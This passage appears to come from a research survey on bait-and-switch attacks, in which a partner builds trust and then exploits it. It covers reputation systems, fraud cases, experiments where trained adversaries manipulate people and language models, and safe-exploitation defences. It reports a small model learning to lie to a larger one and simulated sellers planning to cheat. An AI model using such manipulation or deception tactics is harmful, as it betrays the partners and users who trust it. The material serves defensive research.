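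| Rounds | Conduct | Score after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Bad | 0.900, 0.810, 0.729 |
| 4–5 | Good | 0.756, 0.780 |
| 6 | Bad | 0.702 |
| 7–9 | Good | 0.732, 0.759, 0.783 |
| 10 | Bad | 0.705 |

After using up its initial reputation on three bad actions, the node can misbehave in one round out of four forever. A cleverer schedule can't do much better, because a score that averages the node's actions can stay above 0.7 only if at least 70% of them are good in the long run.

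Faster forgetting lowers a node's score sooner after bad behavior, but it also lets the node recover sooner. If the old score had a weight of 0.99, a node with a perfect record could misbehave 35 times in a row before its score fell below 0.7. If the weight were 0.5, one bad action would lower the score to 0.5, but one good action would then raise it to 0.75. As in the two-delay model, making the delays unequal helps the learner more than lengthening both.

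### Remembering bad conduct longer than good

Adaptive forgetting makes a score fall quickly and recover slowly. Suppose each bad action cuts the score by 20% and each good action closes 5% of the gap between the score and 1. With the threshold still at 0.7, a node can now misbehave in only one round out of 19 without falling below it, instead of one in four.

An honest node that sometimes fails by accident pays for this protection too:

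| Share of actions that fail by accident | Average score under the original rule | Average score with adaptive forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.69 |

At a 10% failure rate, the honest node's average score is below the threshold, so other devices will often refuse to deal with it. A designer could lower the threshold to readmit it, but that would also let dishonest nodes misbehave more.

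In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) propose a scheme that lets nodes regain trust and distinguishes temporary errors from disguised misconduct, and report advantages in a simulated wireless sensor network. Such a scheme can work if accidents and attacks leave different patterns, but not if the attacker imitates an honest node's failures exactly. The attacker may still gain more from each bad action than the honest node does from each failure, because it can choose when to misbehave.

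### TrustGuard

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, add a direct penalty for sudden deterioration. Their system, for networks of computers that deal with one another without a central authority, calculates

trust = α × current conduct + β × past conduct + γ × (current conduct − past conduct)

where γ is larger if conduct is getting worse than if it is improving. In one of their experiments, α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and γ is 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. If a node with a perfect history suddenly behaves as badly as possible, its trust value drops to 0.6, compared with 0.8 without the last term. A node that switches from the worst conduct to the best gets 0.25 instead of 0.2. (The design recommends a decline penalty greater than β, so these settings are milder than intended.)

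TrustGuard can also weight past periods by the inverse of their scores, so that bad periods count most. If a node scored 1 in nine periods and 0.1 in the tenth, its plain average would be 0.91, but its weighted history would be 0.53. The lower score is appropriate if the node was exploiting others in the tenth period, but a node that had a network failure would also keep the low score until that period drops off the record.

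Srivatsa and colleagues simulated a network of about 1,024 nodes, some of them malicious. They measured an attacker's net loss as the average difference between its good conduct and the trust it received, counted as negative when trust exceeded conduct. With a simple trust score, this loss was close to zero however often the attacker switched between good and bad conduct, so the attacker got back through misuse nearly everything it had put into building trust.

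When TrustGuard's record covered 5, 10 and 15 periods, the costs to attackers that switched every 10 periods were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. Most of the rise came once the record was longer than the attacker's cycle. The experiment with the longest record also gave more weight to past conduct, which may explain part of the rise. Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that an attacker that knows the record length will match its cycle to it, much as Liu and Skrzypacz's opportunist does.

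Less regular attacks cost the attacker more than regular switching. Switching at random times costs 2.28 times as much, choosing random levels of good conduct costs 2.08 times as much, and changing gradually costs 1.36 times as much. Regular switching costs the least because the attacker starts misbehaving abruptly, as soon as it has a good reputation.

TrustGuard can keep a long record in little storage by summarising recent periods in detail and older ones more coarsely, so that eight numbers cover 256 periods. With a plain ten-period record, a node that had behaved badly for 100 periods could erase that history in ten. The summaries make this take much longer, though the node can still erase its past after 256 periods.

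Delays in updating the record undo some of this. In another experiment, the attacker's misconduct stayed hidden until a dispute was settled, which could take up to a set fraction of the record length. A maximum delay of 5% of the record length reduced the attacker's cost by 10%, and a maximum of 30% reduced it by 34%.

Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge Dellarocas's opposing result that feedback from before the latest period adds nothing. They reply that this assumes accurate feedback and rational participants, and that history helps to smooth out errors and dishonest reports. Their own results concern the burden on attackers, though, so they don't show how many honest nodes a given penalty would exclude.

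### An exit scam and a credit fraud

In an exit scam, a trusted seller or marketplace takes its customers' money and disappears. Wall Street Market, an illegal online marketplace that mainly sold drugs, did this in April 2019. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that the site had more than 1.15 million customer accounts and 5,400 sellers, and that its operators took a 2% to 6% commission on sales. US prosecutors alleged that after almost three years in business, the operators took about $11 million that users had left in their accounts or in escrow, where the site held payments until a sale was complete.

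At a 4% commission, the operators would have needed another $275 million in sales to earn $11 million honestly. Because they held many customers' money at once, they could cheat all of them before any could warn the others. Operators of illegal markets can also expect the police to shut them down eventually, which makes future commissions worth less and an early exit more attractive.

Bust-out fraud follows a similar plan with borrowed money. The borrower builds a good credit history, obtains higher limits, borrows as much as possible and never repays. In February 2013, the US Department of Justice charged 18 people over a scheme that it said used more than 7,000 false identities to obtain tens of thousands of credit cards. Prosecutors said the group improved the identities' credit ratings by giving credit bureaus false information, and they put confirmed losses at more than $200 million.

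This last step takes less effort than anything in the economic models above, where a manipulator has to behave well to earn a good record. If it can forge the record instead, requiring a longer one may not make manipulation much harder. And because the fraudsters could abandon each identity after using it, a permanent record of the default would not have deterred them.

### From shared records to two agents

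Sobel's theory applies most directly to two agents who meet repeatedly, since it already concerns one person deciding whether to trust another. The weighted scores also apply, because a single learner is open to the same on-off attack if it averages its partner's past conduct and trusts the partner when the average is above a fixed threshold. This is true whether the observations come from other learners or from its own experience.

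Liu and Skrzypacz's cycle is harder to reproduce in a pair because it needs a supply of learners who haven't seen the last betrayal. A learner that remembers every round will have seen it. Unlike a learner that plays only once, it also has a reason to refuse a partner that is rebuilding its record, if refusing now would bring better treatment later. But the cycle can return if the learner's memory is short. The language model in Das and Dube's experiments saw only the last ten rounds, so a partner's betrayal would have disappeared from its view after ten more.

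The two frauds are less informative about pairs because their profits came from betraying many victims at once and leaving for good. A partner that depends on one learner can usually do neither. A pair comes closest to an exit scam when the partner no longer needs the learner and the learner has left it in control of something valuable.

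## Experiments in which people and language models are led to trust

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained artificial agents to manipulate people, and one of them learned a bait-and-switch strategy without being shown it. This is the clearest test so far of how real adaptive learners respond to a partner that has learned to steer them. Experiments with language models are more numerous, but few distinguish a betrayal of trust from ordinary defection.

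### Training a manipulator on human choices

The main experiment used a ten-round trust task. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and decides how much to give a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the artificial trustee returns 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it. An investor who keeps everything finishes with 200 units, which is the safety value. The investor gains by investing only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount. If the investor gives everything each round and the trustee always returns half, each finishes with 300 units.

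Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They used the results to train a small neural network to predict how much a person would invest after any history of play. They then trained the artificial trustee by reinforcement learning against this network, because training against people would have taken too many games. When the trustee later played real people, the network tracked each person's moves and gave the trustee an updated prediction of the next one.

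One version of the trustee, called MAX, learned to maximise its own earnings. Another, called FAIR, learned to make the two players' final totals as equal as possible. Of the new participants, 209 played against MAX and 155 against FAIR.

MAX made large repayments at first, even to people who invested very little. If someone handed over 4 units in an early round, MAX returned up to 9 of the resulting 12. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. FAIR also used high early repayments to encourage cautious investors, so they could not easily have told the two apart at the start.

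MAX earned significantly more than the random trustee or FAIR, and FAIR produced the smallest gap between the players. Dezfouli and colleagues show average earnings only in a chart, but *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives MAX's average against people as 273 units. That is less than the 300 a trustee would get from full investment and an even split, though FAIR didn't achieve that either.

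These control conditions don't include a trustee that was greedy from the first round, so they can't show how much the trustee gained from its early generosity. The stakes were also low, at one cent per unit, and the random trustee in the training data returned half the money on average, so those investors had good reason to keep investing.

In a second task, the adversary's success depended on how well it knew the learner it was steering. People chose between two options 100 times, and the adversary had to assign 25 rewards to each option while steering people towards one of them. It rewarded the target option early, then placed the other option's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the target option 70% of the time. In simulations against the network trained on human choices, this adversary reached 76.4%, but one trained against Q-learning,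 a standard learning algorithm, reached only 58.1%. George, Iyer and colleagues later analysed this kind of steering with a four-unit network in *Attractor Inversion* and proposed an audit to detect it.

### The same method applied to language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated both tasks with four language models, training a separate adversary for each:

| Investor | MAX's earnings in the trust task | Choices of the target option in the second task |
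|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 377 | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 205 (the model earned 224) | 94% |
| GPT-4 | Less than the model earned | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Less than the model earned | 95% |

GPT-3.5 lost the most because it kept investing after low repayments. Gemini-1.5 responded to repayments more strongly than any other model, yet MAX couldn't profit much from it. The two totals imply that Gemini-1.5 invested about 115 units over the ten rounds and got about 139 back, so it ended with 24 units more than if it had never invested. Responding quickly to good treatment did it little harm because it also responded to bad treatment.

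GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely invested more than 10 units, even after the highest repayments, and MAX had to keep making generous repayments to keep them investing. But they were just as cautious with FAIR, steadily reducing their investments even when it made moderate repayments, and both sides earned less as a result.

The three models that resisted MAX best were the easiest to steer in the second task. They settled on an option soon after it first gave a reward and rarely tried the other one, so the adversary could hide the other option's rewards from them. A model's resistance in one game is therefore weak evidence about how it will do in another. All four models are now old, and in the trust task they had to answer with a single number, without written reasoning.

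### Partners that turn on a language model

In most newer studies, the partner changes behaviour according to a script. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had opponents switch strategy partway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in some cases from cooperation to defection. In their table, a language model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. This is weak evidence, because only ten people took part, the paper doesn't name the model, and its introduction gives the opposite result.

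Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, ran a better controlled experiment. Three copies of a model and one scripted teammate each solve part of a password, and the team escapes if a member submits the correct password. Checking a teammate's part costs a coin, but an agent that submits a wrong password dies. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

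With a reliable teammate, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 to 1.3 a game, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. In one condition, the teammate was reliable for three games, wrong in the next two and reliable again for the last six. Opus then averaged 2.5 checks a game, counting only games in which the teammate was right. It had lost some trust in the teammate, but still checked about half as much as it would have with a stranger.

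The effect of the good start varied by model. Chen compared this condition with one in which the teammate failed in the first two games instead, and looked at the share of checks aimed at the teammate in the last three games:

| Model | Failed in games 1 and 2 | Failed in games 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 43% |

The teammate's early reliability made Opus less suspicious later, as a manipulator would want, but the other two models were more suspicious of a teammate that had failed after a good start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. A manipulator might therefore escape notice by spacing out its betrayals.

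The teammate in Chen's experiment had nothing to gain from its errors, so the experiment measures how models react when a teammate proves unreliable, not whether a manipulator could benefit. Each model also had only ten runs in each of these conditions.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests how easily a partner can restore cooperation. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns most over time if both limit their output. In round 6, the experimenters made one firm overproduce, and the language model running the other raised its output from the cooperative level of 3.75 to 5. In round 7, they cut the first firm's output to 2.5, and the model immediately returned to 3.75.

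Exploiting this quick forgiveness by overproducing in one round and apologising in the next would have earned a firm less than steady cooperation, because the apology was expensive. By the game's profit formula, steady cooperation earns about 28.1 a round, while alternating would average about 26.8 even if the model never retaliated. The experiment didn't test whether a smaller apology would have worked, or whether the model would have forgiven a second betrayal.

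### Lies, markets and last rounds

Several other studies involve dishonest partners without a period of trust-building. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), an agent announces that it will cooperate and then doesn't. Models from some families usually stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 points a round, while models from the other families usually didn't and earned 0.45. Because the false promise was about the current round, the experiment measures how long models tolerate betrayal, but not whether a good record made them more tolerant.

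In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to bargain with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights stayed fixed. The players divide coins that are worth more to whoever holds the stronger rock-paper-scissors hand. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take the larger share. It sometimes told its partner that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, accepted the claim and asked for less. Piche and colleagues saw similar exploitation of GPT-5 nano in a single training run. The small model had learned to lie, which is different from learning to build trust and then exploit it.

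Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. When ratings were the only check on sellers, every seller's answers to the researchers' questions showed a plan to cheat at the end of the game. But low-quality goods were most common in the first round, at about 48, then fell to between 10 and 13 a round, which isn't what one would expect from sellers building a reputation to exploit later. When sellers could back their claims with a deposit that they would lose if caught lying, counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. The study doesn't isolate how much a seller's good record misled buyers.

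The evidence is clearer that models defect against a partner when they know which round is the last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10. In its written reasoning, the model often mentioned trust and reputation until the last round, when it turned to strategy and defection. But game theory predicts defection in a known final round, and a model can defect then without planning to mislead anyone.

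Studies that name the bait-and-switch tactic don't isolate it either. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls it "trust camouflage" and argues from other results that its defence would catch the tactic, but includes no dedicated test. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents in New York, lists "delayed compromise" among the tactics that misled agents most. But the researchers sorted existing conversations by tactic instead of assigning tactics at random, so the agents that faced this one may have differed in other ways.

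### Memory, prompts and reasoning

The models in Chen's experiment trusted their teammate only when they had memory, and the versions without it kept checking. However, *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall erodes language models' intention to cooperate. In one of its examples, a model that saw two past rounds weighed only the immediate risk of retaliation, while the same model with 80 rounds summarised the whole record of cooperation. That record contained no betrayal, so the example doesn't show which memory length would have been safer.

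When Piche and colleagues prompted models to reciprocate, as in tit-for-tat, the models did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed to cooperate robustly in two games that were more complex. Training with a method called Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for reciprocating, worked better than prompting. A newly trained opponent couldn't exploit the resulting agents and learned to cooperate with them instead, although two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play.

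Letting agents send messages can make them more forgiving. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them. Honest messages let the agent tell a mistake from a deliberate defection, but a manipulator could send the same messages after defecting on purpose.

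It is still unclear how reasoning affects a model's vulnerability to baiting. GPT-OSS-120B accepted an absurd claim at low reasoning effort, but Piche and colleagues didn't report the same contest at high effort. A model that reasons for longer might notice such a lie, but it still couldn't tell a sincere partner from one who imitates sincerity perfectly.

### From the laboratory to deployed agents

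The human experiment shows that a manipulator can learn to exploit people from records of ordinary play, without practising on them. A language model is an easier target in that a manipulator can practise on it. Piche and colleagues could train directly against a fixed model, and anyone with access to a deployed model can probe it many times. If the same model runs thousands of agents, a strategy that works on one may work on many.

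The human results can't show how vulnerable a particular model is, though. MAX earned more from GPT-3.5 than from people and less from the other three models, and the adversaries in the second task worked best on the kind of learner they had trained against. The language-model results are also limited, because they come from particular models playing small games. A deployed agent may be able to check a partner's claims, consult its owner or refuse a large transaction, but it may also face longer conversations and partners with more to gain from deceiving it. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) urges researchers to move beyond trust games designed around the limits of human experiments and study more significant economic cooperation between AI agents.

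Deployed models may also win people's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people exchanged messages for seven days with a human operator and a language model, both following the same instructions, and trusted the language model more. When the researchers then revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

### The missing experiment

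A decisive study would randomly assign each model to one of four scripted partners: always friendly, always hostile, friendly then hostile, or hostile then friendly. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) shows that this design is practical. It tested a trust-learning algorithm, not a language model, against partners that switched in each direction. The algorithm lost some rounds before withdrawing from the partner that turned hostile, and it began to cooperate with the one that turned friendly.

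The study would then add a partner trained, like MAX, to choose when to betray the model. Comparing its earnings with those of the always-hostile partner would show how much it gained by acting friendly first. Researchers would need to count the friendly moves it took to win the model's trust and the betrayals before the model withdrew, then check whether the same friendly moves worked again. They could measure withdrawal as *SODE* (2026) does, by how much less often a model cooperates after its partner exploits it than after mutual cooperation.

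The model's earnings with the partner that turned friendly would show how much it lost by being cautious. Researchers who can read a model's internal states, as Das and Dube did with fixed opponents, could also check whether a model that keeps cooperating after a betrayal still represents its partner as friendly, or represents the change but doesn't act on it. Repeating the experiment with different memory lengths, prompts and amounts of reasoning would show which changes reduce the losses from betrayal without also driving away partners that have reformed.

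## Bounded credit and other limits on acting on a model

A learner that can't tell a sincere partner from a perfect imitator can still limit how much it loses to the imitator. Unlike anomaly tests, which try to correct the learner's beliefs, the safeguards in this section restrict only what it stakes on them. One reason to do this, given in *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019), is that an agent generally can't expect to predict another agent as complicated as itself, so a better model isn't always available.

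### Safe Policy Selection

McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is at most ε below the safety value, whatever the partner does. In rock-paper-scissors the safety value is 0. Suppose the learner's model predicts rock, and the learner plays paper 43% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 23%. On average, the learner earns 0.2 if the partner plays rock and loses 0.1 otherwise, so this strategy is 0.1-safe. Playing paper every time would earn 1 against rock but lose 1 against scissors.

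A fixed ε has drawbacks against both kinds of partner. A manipulator could take ε from the learner in every round, and the learner could never take full advantage of a partner it had understood correctly. McCracken and Bowling's rule, Safe Policy Selection, therefore treats ε as a budget that depends on results. In each round the learner picks, from all the strategies that are ε-safe at its current budget, the one its model rates highest. It then updates the budget:

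ε(*t*+1) = ε(*t*) + *f*(*t*+1) + V(*t*) − *r**

Here ε(*t*) is the budget for round *t*, and *r** is the safety value. V(*t*) is the expected payoff of the learner's mixed strategy against the move the partner made, so V(*t*) − *r** is what the learner gained or lost by not playing safe. The decay term, *f*(*t*+1), is a small allowance the learner receives whatever happens. McCracken and Bowling set *f*(*t*) to β/*t*, where β is the gap between the safety value and the worst payoff in the game. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the allowances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

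The worst possible partner takes the whole budget every time:

| Round | Budget | Loss in the round | Allowance for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/101 |

Over 1,000 rounds the learner loses 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 points. No other partner can make it lose more, because the learner never stakes more than its budget. That budget always equals its allowances plus its net gains so far, so its net losses can't exceed the allowances. The total loss keeps growing, but slowly enough that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

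In a zero-sum game, this makes bait-and-switch almost worthless. If a manipulator lets the learner win 100 points, the learner has a budget of more than 100, and the manipulator may then win those points back. But the manipulator had to lose them first, so over 1,000 rounds it can't expect to finish more than 7.5 points ahead.

### The rule in a tournament

To test whether the rule also hindered good models, McCracken and Bowling took 24 modelling programs and one random player from an international rock-paper-scissors competition. They added the rule to one program at a time and left its opponents unchanged. Every pair played 1,000 rounds, and each test consisted of 50 tournaments. Fifteen of the 24 programs scored significantly higher with the rule. Four scored lower, but not significantly.

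| Program | Total score alone | Total score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder (ranked 1st) | 4,123 | 4,116 |
| RussRocker4 (ranked 11th) | 1,583 | 2,731 |
| Peterbot (ranked last) | −19,674 | 101 |

RussRocker4 improved because it stopped losing heavily to stronger programs. Its loss to Iocaine Powder shrank from 519 points to 14, while its wins over the three weakest programs stayed about the same or grew. (The limit of 7.5 applies to expected payoffs, so an actual loss can exceed it by chance.) The rule interfered in a few matches. Knucklehead, another weak program, had beaten Peterbot by 803 points and now beat it by only 279. McCracken and Bowling's explanation is that even slightly different play can cause the opponent to switch styles.

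They also tried Hedge, the no-regret rule described earlier, to choose between a program's advice and random play. Hedge significantly raised the scores of 12 programs but lowered those of five strong ones. It can only mix the two options it is given. A mixture of "always paper" and random play gains 1 point against rock for each point it risks, while the 43–33–23 strategy, which Safe Policy Selection can choose, gains 2.

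The tournament didn't include opponents designed to beat the rule, but the proof covers them. McCracken and Bowling warn that the guarantee doesn't hold in games where a move changes the later situation as well as the current payoff.

### Staking only what the partner has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, removed even the small expected loss that Safe Policy Selection allows. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

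The learner starts with no budget for risk and builds one from gifts. A partner gives a gift when it plays a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the learner's equilibrium strategies, because the learner then earns more than the value of the game without taking a risk. Suppose players in rock-paper-scissors could also forfeit a round, giving the other player 1 point regardless of that player's choice. Each time the partner forfeits, a learner playing at random gains a point that it can later risk by acting on its model of the partner.

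Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because a random player averages 0 against any opponent. A learner that had to be perfectly safe would keep playing at random even against a partner that always played rock. McCracken and Bowling's allowance solves this by letting the learner risk a few points from the start.

The learner also has to count its winnings in expectation. Suppose it plays two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random in the first, and stakes whatever it actually won on its model in the second. The partner knows the rule and can predict the model:

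| Result of round 1 | Chance | What happens in round 2 | Learner's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 1 | 1/3 | Stakes the point and loses it | 0 |
| Draws | 1/3 | Plays at random | 0 |
| Loses 1 | 1/3 | Plays at random | −1 |

The learner averages −1/3, below its safety value, because it loses back what it won by luck but never recovers what it lost by bad luck. If it counted expected winnings instead, it would have nothing to stake, because random play in the first round had an expected payoff of 0 whatever the partner did.

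Counting this way gives Safe Policy Selection's update without the allowance. Ganzfried and Sandholm offer several ways to use the budget. One risks up to the full amount in each round, and another plays an equilibrium strategy until the gifts cover the most that a best response to the model could lose.

All of these methods need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is often out of reach. Jeary and Turrini put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10¹⁶¹, so players of that game have to use approximations. They replace the value of the game with the worst case of whatever strategy σ the learner starts with:

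*v*′ = min over partner strategies τ of *u*(σ, τ)

If a poker program's starting strategy could lose at most 0.05 chips a hand, *v*′ is −0.05, and a hand in which the program expects to break even adds 0.05 to its budget. The program can then exploit its partner's mistakes and still be sure that its expected result is no worse than that original worst case. Jeary and Turrini adapted Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms in this way and report better results on simplified forms of poker.

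The guarantee is no better than the starting strategy's worst case. A rock-paper-scissors player that starts with "always rock" has a worst case of −1, so it would count every draw as a gift of 1 point.

### Fixing a degree of trust

A learner can also hedge by deciding in advance how far to trust its model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced the best-known method, the restricted Nash response, in 2007. The learner imagines a partner that must follow the model with probability *w* and otherwise plays as well as it can. In a zero-sum game, the learner chooses the strategy *s* that maximises

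*w* × U(*s*, model) + (1 − *w*) × U(*s*, worst reply to *s*)

where U is the learner's expected payoff. If the model predicts rock in rock-paper-scissors, the answer depends on *w* like this:

| Trust in the model (*w*) | Learner's strategy | Payoff if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
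| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the possible gain for a third of the risk, while tossing a coin between "always paper" and random play would get half the gain for half the risk. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, note that every restricted Nash response is a strategy that Safe Policy Selection would choose at some budget. Unlike that budget, a fixed *w* doesn't respond to losses, so a manipulator that kept the learner wrongly predicting rock could take 1/3 of a point every round, or 333 points over 1,000 rounds.

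*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same conflict between safety and exploitation with a search that runs during play. The method, Safe Exploitation Search, revises the learner's strategy for the part of the game it has reached and limits how much worse the new strategy can be than the original.

The terms of the trade depend on the game. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates it with matching pennies, in which the learner wins a point by matching the partner's choice of heads or tails and loses a point otherwise. The learner has received a belief about the partner that may be wrong, and combines the best response to it with an even mixture of heads and tails. If it gives the best response a weight of λ and expects mostly heads, its average payoff is

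λ(2*y** − 1)

where *y** is the true chance that the partner plays heads. Against a partner that always plays heads, the learner earns λ and so misses 1 − λ. Against one that always plays tails, it loses λ. The missed gain and the possible loss always add up to 1, so the learner can't reduce one without increasing the other by the same amount. Rock-paper-scissors offers better terms only because the learner has a third move to hedge with.

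### Partners with interests of their own

In a zero-sum game, a partner that helps itself hurts the learner by the same amount. In other games the partner that plays best for itself may be quite different from the one that does the most harm. Damer and Gini therefore give the learner two separate controls. It chooses the strategy *s* that maximises

*w* × U(*s*, prediction) + (1 − *w*) × U(*s*, partner's best response to *s*)

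but only from strategies that earn at least V − *r* against every possible move, where V is the safety value. The weight *w* expresses how likely the prediction is to be right, and the risk factor *r* limits the loss if the partner is simply hostile. The learner estimates *w* from how well each explanation fits past moves, and sets *r* by Safe Policy Selection.

Their main example is a five-move relative of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves also earn both players a bonus and others cost both a penalty. When the prediction is rock and *r* is large, the learner behaves as follows:

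| Weight on the prediction | Payoff if the prediction is right | Payoff if the partner best-responds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Above 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

At 0.6 the two choices are equally good, since a 60% chance of gaining 0.8 balances a 40% chance of losing 1.2. In 100-round games against a partner that knew the learner's strategy and best-responded to it, Damer and Gini's method identified the type of partner within 10 to 20 rounds and did well. Safe Policy Selection on its own treated that partner as hostile and got only the safety value. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a related hedge for games with several players, where the learner assigns each of the others a separate probability of following the model.

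Damer and Gini also found a class of games in which a limit measured from the safety value does not restrain the learner. Suppose the partner has a punishing move that takes 10 points from the learner whatever the learner does. The safety value is then −10. If misplaced trust could lose the learner at most 5 points, trusting is safe by this standard, and the learner will follow its model however unreliable the model is. An uneventful round in which it scored 0 would even add 10 points to its budget.

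### Checking a strategy before playing it

Safety is easier to guarantee when it doesn't depend on the model. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that represents the partner by a set of strategies very likely to include the true one, and so keeps the expected payoff above the safety value with high probability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead check the finished strategy. Their learner looks for actions that its opponent clearly takes more or less often than an equilibrium player would, builds a cautious model from them, and calculates a restricted response. Before playing the response, it works out how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards it if that amount exceeds a set limit. If the model is wrong, the learner may win less, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

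Li and Huang tested this on 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand:

| Learner's method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Most a perfect opponent could take per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a fixed degree of trust | 0.193 | 0.143 |
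| Restricted response checked against the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Tossing a coin between the model's advice and safe play was again a poor hedge. It earned only slightly more than the checked strategy but exposed the learner to nearly 14 times the loss.

In one test, a direct bait-and-switch, the opponent showed an obvious weakness until the learner began to exploit it, then played the best response to the learner's new strategy. The learner lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it, or about 7 chips compared with 1,000 over an 800-hand match.

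This protection made the learner slow to exploit real weaknesses. The learner needed about a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent took an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but an 800-hand match supplied only tens of observations for each kind of decision. Of 12 opponents with small weaknesses spread throughout their play, the learner acted against one in 800-hand matches and seven in 5,000-hand matches. The check took about three milliseconds, but it has to cover every possible line of play, which is practical only in small games. Because the budget applies to each hand, the permitted loss grows with the length of the match (to 120 chips over 800 hands), whereas the total loss permitted by Safe Policy Selection barely grows.

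### A limit on risk is also a limit on learning

A learner that risks nothing may never find out whether it would benefit from trusting its partner. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) studies this in poker-like games, where a player who folds doesn't show any cards. A learner that uses only the cards it sees to estimate how its opponent plays each hand has no data on the folded hands. More data of the same kind makes the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

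The learner can get better data by keeping hands going until both players show their cards. Guo requires every such probe to keep the learner's worst-case expected payoff within a margin ρ of its equilibrium guarantee. He proves that this limit holds whatever model or data the learner uses to choose among the permitted strategies, and even if the opponent adapts. He also measures how often the learner can observe a given decision within the limit. This frequency rises with ρ, steeply at first and then more slowly. For some decisions it is zero when ρ is zero, so the learner can observe them only by accepting some risk. For those decisions, in the simplest case, doubling a small margin halves the number of hands needed for a given accuracy.

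With a million hands, probing raised the learner's guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692 against an opponent that folded too often. But Guo's statistical results assume that the opponent's strategy is fixed. A manipulator could behave well whenever it recognised a probe, leaving only the method's limit on losses to protect the learner.

A similar problem arises in a version of the trust game where the learner sees what its partner does only after trusting it. A learner with no budget would never trust its partner, so it would avoid manipulators but also miss sincere partners.

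### Credit in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of these methods come from zero-sum games, in which the learner has no cooperation to lose. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same accounting gives a system of credit. The safety value is 1, and a learner that cooperates is exposed to a payoff of 0, so it needs 1 point of credit to cooperate for certain. With a quarter of a point, it can cooperate at most a quarter of the time. Apart from the small allowances, each round changes its credit as follows:

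| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | +2 | −1 |
| **Learner defects** | +4 | 0 |

Credit lets the learner respond quickly to a partner that reforms. If the learner is defecting and the partner cooperates once, the learner has 4 points to risk and can return to cooperation in the next round. A manipulator can also get 4 points of credit by cooperating once.

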